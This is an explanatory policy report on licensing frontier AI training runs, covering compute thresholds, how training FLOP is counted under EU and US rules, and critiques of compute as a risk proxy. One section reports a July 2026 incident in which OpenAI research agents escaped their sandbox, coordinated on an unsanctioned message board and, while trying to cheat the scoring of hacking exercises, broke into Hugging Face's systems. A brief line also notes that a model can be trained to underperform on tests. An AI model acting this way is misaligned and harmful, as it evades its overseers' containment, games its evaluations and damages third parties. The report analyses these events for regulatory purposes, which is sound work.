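# Prior approval of frontier AI training runs: compute thresholds and licensing criteria

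## What prior approval of a training run means

Prior approval of frontier AI training runs is a proposed form of regulation that would require a company to get a public authority's permission before it begins training a very capable AI model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that is among the most capable of its time. A training run is one planned period of computation in which the developer's computers use large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The permission is a license, which can cover a company, a run, a finished model or a data center, and usually comes with conditions.

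Support for prior approval has shifted quickly. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2025 the US government opposed even state laws that demanded much less of developers. Concern returned in April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help.

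### How a developer makes a frontier model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a huge quantity of text and other data through the model. At each step, software compares the model's prediction with the real data and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most capable systems take months to train and occupy a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. Before the run starts, the company has a plan, a budget, a data set and reserved chips, but no model. An authority that steps in at this point can examine only those things and evidence from earlier models.

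Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to make it) five- to twentyfold. A regulator who reviewed only the pre-training plan could therefore face a noticeably stronger model some months later. One remedy is a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until the developer meets a condition or the authority agrees.

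The company then uses the model internally, which outsiders rarely see. Staff test the model, write code with it and have it carry out long tasks as an agent with software tools. Some models never leave this stage. An authority could inspect how the company contains and monitors such a model, or test the model itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

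Release is the last stage and the one most like the sale of an ordinary product. The developer offers the model to customers through an online service or publishes its parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download. Belfield describes a "release gate" at this point, where regulators review independent test results and, if unsatisfied, send the company back for more tests, more safeguards or further training. The stages overlap in practice, since a company may continue post-training a model after releasing it.

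### From notice to prohibition

Governments can intervene at any of these stages, with very different degrees of force. The lightest intervention is notification, where the developer tells an authority what it is doing and carries on. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Disclosure goes further by informing the public. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce severe risks.

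An audit is a check by an outside party. Illinois will have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new American rules. Legislators have found even audits contentious. CSIS notes that legislators in New York and California removed a requirement to use outside evaluators or auditors from drafts of their states' laws.

US merger law offers a clear example of a review with a waiting period. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger file papers with the federal antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for thirty days. If the agencies do nothing, the merger may go ahead.

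When prior approval is required, a regulator's silence means the developer can't start the training run. A rocket operator likewise can't launch until the regulator grants a license, however long that takes, and has to make the case that the launch is safe. Belfield cites rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments as precedents for requiring approval of training runs. A prohibition is stricter, since no application can succeed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, proposes that nobody may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who try.

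A rule's formal label does not always determine how much force it has. CSIS described the federal government's pre-release model review, as set up in June 2026, as voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's arrangement as de facto licensing. A bill can also combine degrees of restriction. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place, so a temporary prohibition would give way to something closer to approval.

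### Rules for models that do not yet exist

Under prior approval, a developer needs permission for a training run before the model whose safety is in doubt exists. Regulators of dams and drugs have more to examine. An application to build a dam includes drawings of a particular wall across a particular river. Drug laws cover medicines that nobody has invented yet, but by the time a company applies to sell one, regulators can analyze the substance and read trial results. A legislature writing a law on training runs in 2026 has to cover a model that a company will start training in 2029, using methods that may not exist yet, and the company has to be able to tell in advance that the law applies to it.

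Belfield observes that developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. This makes it hard to require permission for any model that will have specified dangerous abilities, though Belfield grants that such a rule would be more direct. For example, the Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." A developer deciding whether to start a run has no finished model to test against that definition, and even a tester who had one might face some argument about what counts as broad.

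Commercial criteria have a related problem, because a test based on a model's revenue cannot trigger a review before the model is trained. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on emergency shutdowns from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That may still be a sensible test for deciding whose running systems the government can switch off.

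Another option is to let an official set the definition. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would give the head of the new agency total authority to define "advanced" AI, with a threshold that changes as the technology does. This makes it easier to keep the law current, but companies have to check the official's latest decision to know whether it covers them.

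### Why regulators turned to compute

Training compute is one of the few relevant facts about a model that a developer can estimate before the model exists. Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for using compute in regulation, start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risks. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a company that cuts it to avoid a rule will generally end up with a weaker model. Because compute tracks the cost of training, a high threshold spares small firms. US and EU authorities had both adopted the measure by 2024. A US executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure.

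The other attraction is that large training runs need a lot of physical infrastructure. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. Newer chips are much faster, but a frontier run still needs a large building, a great deal of electricity and a large order of chips. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computing a customer used without learning what the customer was training. Belfield, projecting from 2024 trends, thought that a run in 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. He expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. He also noted that each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers,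 whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

This approach depends on compute continuing to drive progress. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling laws began to fail, if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute required, or if developers learned to spread a run over many distant sites. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter to alert the regulator to models that need closer tests, which can then determine what safeguards are needed.

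A permit system could also use compute to determine who has to apply, and other evidence to determine who gets a license. But misclassifying a model would have more serious consequences than under a notification system. A developer whose harmless model crosses a notification threshold has to do some paperwork. Under prior approval, the same developer can't proceed until an official has reviewed the application, and a dangerous model below the threshold gets no review.

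### Before training or before release

Because capabilities are so hard to predict, reviewing a model after training has the advantage that it can be tested. The argument for a review before training is that a model can do harm or be stolen before its release. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, at which it could probably stop theft by criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders.

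An incident in July 2026 illustrates the argument. The main account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these exercises, the agents, which were copies of a model working on separate tasks, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Some got both by exploiting a shared service for downloading software packages. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how far it went. OpenAI then resumed cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Agents that were stuck on very hard or impossible hacking exercises looked for ways to cheat the scoring, and on July 11 they broke into the production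 systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. The figures are estimates because the researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The researchers did not examine the events during training, so the account of the warning signs in May and June is OpenAI's own.

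A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this model, which OpenAI never planned to release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, has the same gap. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

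It is much less clear that requiring permission before training would have prevented the attack. An official reviewing OpenAI's application in April would have seen no message board or break-in, because neither had happened yet. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and probing of its infrastructure became more frequent over the course of a training run that contributed to the model, so the evidence appeared during training. A license could still have helped by requiring OpenAI to monitor its models' written reasoning, provided that it also covered the testing that followed the run. OpenAI says the monitoring software it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on those tests. The incident is strong evidence for supervision before release, but weaker evidence for making that supervision a single approval decision before training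 starts.

### Whether any law requires permission to train

As of December 4, 2026, no known law requires official permission to begin a training run. This is more certain for the United States and the European Union than for China and the rest of Asia, where such a law could exist without having drawn notice abroad. Heim and Koessler mention an early Chinese draft law that used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI," but the consequence they report is heightened safety and security duties rather than a permit requirement. The EU AI Act requires developers above its threshold to give notice, evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders, but it does not require them to wait for consent before training.

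The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI development, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

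Some bills in Congress would require AI companies to get permission. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, but it requires approval before release, not before training. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a permit for training. Wilkins reports that AI companies would need credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced systems, and would have to open their data centers and other infrastructure to the department. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Wilkins was unsure whether the party's moderates would support the bill. AP also notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

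## Counting training compute before a run begins

Under a permit rule with a compute threshold, a developer would have to estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The developer can base this estimate on the model's design or on the chips it plans to use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, allow either method.

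### Estimating from the model and from the chips

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives a simple formula:

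training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly ten times the EU threshold and just under the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about as many parameters but took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service.

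A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the developer should count only the active parameters, those that process a given token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them on each token would still come to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using all 2 trillion in the formula would give a figure five times too high.

The other method starts from the hardware:

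training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%. Chips run below peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Suppose the same developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and expects 40% utilization. Together the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. They need 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days, to reach 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

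Before a run, the hardware formula is often more useful for predicting how long training will take than for predicting total compute. If the developer has fixed the number of parameters and tokens, low utilization makes the run longer but barely changes the number of operations. If it has instead reserved the chips for 56 days and will train for as long as it has them, the total rises with utilization, from 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% to 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 60%. An authority reading a forecast would need to know whether the developer has fixed the parameters and tokens or the training time.

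Once training is under way, chip records capture work that the parameter formula misses, whatever the training method. But they cannot show what each operation was for, and the developer has no such records for computing it bought through another company's online service. The records can also include work that the law leaves out. For example, developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and the European Commission does not require them to count the repeated work.

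When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In the example, a hardware estimate 1.4 times the parameter estimate would be 1.34 × 10²⁶, and the geometric mean would be 1.14 × 10²⁶. The choice of method alone could then determine whether the developer needed a permit. Averaging does not correct an error that both estimates share, such as leaving out a later stage of training.

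### Deciding what goes into the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. A law can define the total differently, so a developer can't rely on outsiders' estimates for its model.

In the example, spending another 10% on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would raise the total from 9.6 × 10²⁵ to about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to change the result. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should exclude post-training compute because the research on scaling laws measured pre-training, and because developers fine-tune a model so often that they would have to keep recalculating. They also thought excluding it would make little difference, since fine-tuning usually took about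 1% as much compute as pre-training and, apart from one small robotics model, no more than about 14%.

That last argument is weaker than it used to be. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. The EU AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, including fine-tuning before release. Even so, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asked for it. They reason that thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten. This seems sensible when crossing a threshold triggers a notification, but it could let a developer leave out the post-training that takes the example past 10²⁶.

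Synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model or an earlier version of the same model, is harder to count. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate it if the data is not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing 10 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model would add 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the example, not including the compute to train on them. The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A company could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then use it too.

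Erben and colleagues would generally exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that developers can reuse for other models, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble names synthetic data generation as part of the count. They would include this compute when the data depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the result took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning on language models is similar, since the model generates many attempts and learns from their scores.

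Developers also abandon a lot of work. The Commission excludes safety tests and experiments that only taught the staff something. If a run goes wrong in its sixth week and engineers restart it from a copy saved in the fifth, the compute used after that copy was saved would probably not count either, because the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That compute would still appear in the chip records, so the developer would need to document the restart to explain why the records don't match the reported total.

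Many new models begin with the parameters of an older one. The Commission requires developers to add the compute that went into those parameters, and to do the same when they merge several models. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest contribution when a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would then count as 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. The researchers recognize that a developer could use this to hide compute but see no evidence that anyone does.

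When a developer uses distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model. The developer counts only the compute used to train the new model and generate any private data. If it instead copied the parameters of a 10²⁷ FLOP model, its count would start at 10²⁷. Both methods can pass on many of the older model's abilities, so this exclusion is probably the largest gap in the EU's count.

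Chips work faster at lower numerical precision, that is, with shorter, less exact numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, so the change shortens a run without affecting its total. Erben and colleagues offer some support for counting this way, noting that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost as well with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. They also suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula might fall to 0.16 for an experimental kind of network that uses 1-bit numbers, based on how much less energy each operation uses. The example would then come to only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the EU threshold, with parameters and tokens unchanged. This discount is less convincing and hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule, because using less energy per operation does not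 reduce the number of operations.

Splitting a run across several data centers doesn't reduce the total when the threshold applies to the model. The developer calculates the operations at each site and adds them up. Each cloud provider may know only its own share, so this duty has to fall on the developer. (Whether an authority could check the sum is a separate problem of enforcement.)

When two companies train the same model, it is less clear who should add up the compute. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another licenses it and adds 2 × 10²⁵. The model has passed 10²⁶, but neither company used that much. The Commission treats all work by a developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's development, so hiring a contractor does not reset the count. It has separate rules for unrelated companies that modify a model. Erben and colleagues recommend notification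 as soon as the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. The second company would then need the first company's figure, or enough information about the model and its data to estimate it.

### How American definitions compare

The EU has written far more about how to count training compute than American legislators have. Its rules also remain in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed other duties but left those for general-purpose models on schedule.

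California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law also applies to developers that have begun training a model and intend to use enough compute to pass the threshold.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives from Representative Jay Obernolte, has the same threshold and almost the same list of activities. Both texts include integer operations, so developers could not avoid the count by switching to integer arithmetic. But the bill is less clear about unfinished runs. It covers companies that have "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the first week of a run, no such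 model exists. A court would probably look at the planned total, since the word "initiated" would otherwise add very little. California's text avoids this doubt by referring to intention.

For the two companies, the FRONTIER Act's definition would add the compute from the original run to that of the later work, making the result a frontier model. It is uncertain whether the second company would become a frontier developer after using only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill combines the revenue and AI spending of affiliated companies to determine whether a developer is "large," but has no similar provision for their compute. The definition also leaves out synthetic data, abandoned runs and inherited parameters that the developer does not modify. The bill's rulemaking section lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold with at least 180 days' notice, but offers no method for counting compute.

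California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been a derivative of the old one. This would have spared many small modifiers from recalculating all the compute used to train a model, but it would also have given developers a second threshold to stay just below.

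### Forecasts close to the threshold

A developer's forecast becomes more accurate as the run approaches. Erben and colleagues give approximate timings, which vary between companies:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months | Maximum computing capacity, approximate number of parameters |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months | Architecture, amount of training data, preliminary plan |
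| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks | Tested architecture and settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks | Final configuration, reserved chips |

They favor notification at the last of these stages, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. This timing would work poorly for a permit, because the authority would have at most two weeks to decide while a very expensive cluster was ready to use. If the developer applied three months earlier, the authority would have time for a proper review, but the compute forecast might not yet show whether the run needed one.

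The European Commission tells developers to estimate cumulative compute before a large pre-training run starts. They may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document their assumptions. If the estimate meets the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

A 30% margin of error matters a lot for a run close to the threshold, but little for one at ten times the threshold. If the developer in the example reports 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. Any run forecast at between 77% and 143% of the threshold could end up on either side of it. Suppose for illustration that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15%, so that 30% is two standard deviations. A run forecast at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP then has about a 39% chance of exceeding 10²⁶. To reduce that chance to 5%, the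 developer would have to plan for about 8 × 10²⁵.

Which companies face this problem depends on where the threshold is set. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. At that level, developers of the largest models, which are now well above the EU threshold, might have to worry about the accuracy of their forecasts.

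The Commission allows a 30% margin for honest error in compute estimates, but this does not move the threshold. A developer whose estimate is just below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone yet. It must monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission once it knows the total will cross the threshold. This is a good solution for a notification rule.

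Suppose prior approval is required at 10²⁶ operations, and the developer counts only pre-training, forecasts 9.6 × 10²⁵ and starts without a permit. It would cross the threshold a little over 40% of the way through post-training. It would then have a powerful model that it had no permission to finish, and the authority would have to decide whether to grant a permit under pressure from a company that had already spent most of its budget.

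One remedy is to require companies to apply whenever their forecast exceeds 7.7 × 10²⁵, so that even a 30% overrun could not take an unreviewed run past 10²⁶. The authority would then review some runs that were never going to reach the threshold. Another remedy is to let a run start without a permit if its forecast is below 10²⁶, but require the developer to update the forecast at set intervals and to stop before 10²⁶ if it has no approval by then. This is fair because the developer decides how many tokens to train on and can stop the run. Most overruns would come from a choice to train for longer or to add more post-training. Erben and colleagues propose that developers submit minimum and maximum training durations with their notification, and a licensing authority could base its decision on the maximum.

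Both remedies assume that a run has a beginning and a planned end. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may instead train their models continuously, adding compute over a long time. They would then require notification when a developer commits to a training program that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The length of that period would matter as much as the threshold. A developer adding 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month would reach 10²⁶ after 20 months, so a rule with a one-year period would not cover it at the start.

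## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

An accurate compute count helps a licensing authority only if compute predicts well how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is linked to prediction errors, prediction errors to capabilities, and capabilities to risks, but they acknowledge that each link can fail. Some abilities get worse as models grow, at least for a while, and others seem to appear suddenly. The risk from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

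They still consider compute the best first filter, partly because test scores are easier to manipulate. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much weaker. A high compute threshold also spares small developers. By their 2024 estimates, renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, which is more than most startups or university groups could spend on one model.

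### Compute and test scores

The best evidence on how closely compute tracks capability comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance. But at the frontier, compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model at the start of the period (Llama 2 70B) and 88% for the best model at the end (GPT-4.5).

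These results are compatible because the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed any differences in technique. On average, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. But among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

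If that spread is roughly symmetrical, a model at the 90th percentile performs like a typical model with about six times its compute. A very efficient model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then match a typical one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁶. Compute is therefore useful for separating frontier models from models a thousand times smaller, but unreliable for ranking models within a factor of ten of each other. The data end in March 2025, and the compute estimates use the parameter formula and leave out most reinforcement learning.

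### Hooker's critique and the replies

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker worked for a model developer at the time, as head of Cohere For AI (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*). One of her main arguments is that small models often outperform much larger ones. For example, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores from models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

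Hooker's finding that some small models beat larger ones is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems. Compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on much more text can make up part of the difference in compute. The small models were also newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparisons mostly reflect progress over time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

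By 2025, models trained with more compute were no longer always more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. Still, a compute threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5 only if it fell between the amounts used to train them.

Hooker's stronger argument is that nobody can use scaling laws to calculate the compute at which a particular danger begins. These laws forecast a model's prediction errors fairly well, but regulators need to know when the model will be able to help someone build a weapon. Programming ability has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Hooker points out that neither the US nor the EU justified the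 threshold it chose.

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold can instead be based on the frontier, because nobody has experience with models beyond it. In 2024, the most capable models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the EU threshold covered the frontier and the American one covered models beyond it. This is a reasonable justification, though it ties the threshold to the frontier of a particular year.

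They also reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds, which they propose only as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is more skeptical of thresholds but reaches a similar position. It objects that compute requirements vary widely between kinds of model, that thresholds go out of date quickly, and that compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model. It concludes that legislators should not rely on compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. Hooker would keep compute as one part of a broader index of risk.

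### Better methods make capability cheaper

As researchers improve training methods and model designs, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the time until a given capability needs only a tenth of the compute is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute today will require 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.1 years, or in 1.3 years if efficiency grows sixfold every year.

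*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives several estimates of the actual rate. Across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Another estimate comes from the falling price of running open models on difficult science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The paper cautions that this estimate covers few models over a short time. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold improvement from methods shared across the industry over about 1.6 years. The table converts these figures into yearly rates, with confidence intervals in parentheses where the source gives them.

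| Estimate | Improvement per year | Years until a tenfold saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 2.3 (1.2–4.0) |
| Price of running open models | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 2.0 (1.2–5.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5× | About 1.9 |
| Range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 1.3–3.3 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A tripling every year is therefore a reasonable central assumption, though the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The rate may also differ between companies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale and have mostly benefited developers with a lot of compute, so a small developer may have to wait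 longer than the table suggests.

The US executive order set its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year since, a developer in October 2026 could match the capabilities of a 10²⁶-operation model from 2023 with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU threshold. This is a serious problem if regulators chose the threshold because they feared what a model trained with that much compute could do in 2023. It matters less if they wanted to examine models that go beyond previous experience, because the compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, moving them further above the threshold.

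The most efficient developers matter more than the average developer in judging which models could escape review. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. The compute required fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Because 15% is a low score, the compute needed for the dangerous abilities of frontier models has not necessarily fallen nearly as fast.

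### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reasoning models combine two other ways of getting more from a given amount of pre-training. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to work through problems at length, and the model then uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run it, to answer each question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around large pre-training runs could become ineffective if these methods took over. He expected that many more companies might then reach the frontier, making them harder for regulators to track. Developers still carry out large runs, as the growth in compute shows, but the size of a run is now less closely related to the model's abilities.

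On the capability scale created by Ho and colleagues, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. GPT-4.5, a very large non-reasoning model, scored 2.09, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model released some months earlier, scored 2.16. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.47 and its larger contemporary o3 scored 2.51, a difference equal to less than a month of progress at the frontier. OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models, and a single scale hides differences between skills. Even so, the scores are a reason not to assume that a smaller model will be years behind.

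The EU and California count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, but some operations improve a model more than others. A developer that uses its compute for effective reinforcement learning may end up with a stronger model than one that uses the same total for pre-training.

Inference compute is a bigger gap. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the EU and former US thresholds ignore it. He suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. He cites no evidence for these particular numbers, but they can be roughly checked against an estimate quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability* that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by increasing training compute by a factor of 10 to 100. If the same trade-off holds in reverse, a model trained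 with 100 times less compute would need 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. That would make a popular chatbot far too expensive to run, but someone who needed to solve one dangerous problem might accept it.

Users can also make a model more capable without changing its training compute. Hooker gives the example of a model that can use a search system or take whole books as input, and so could draw on biological or cybersecurity information it never learned.

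Heim and Koessler answered that improvements after pre-training also help large models, and that some of these improvements help large models more than small ones. They doubted that such improvements would let a model surpass others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and suggested that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten. Their argument supports using compute to rank models better than it supports using compute to protect the public from a fixed danger, because a small model that can help with a cyberattack is just as useful to the attacker even if a larger model would be better.

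### Distillation from a larger model

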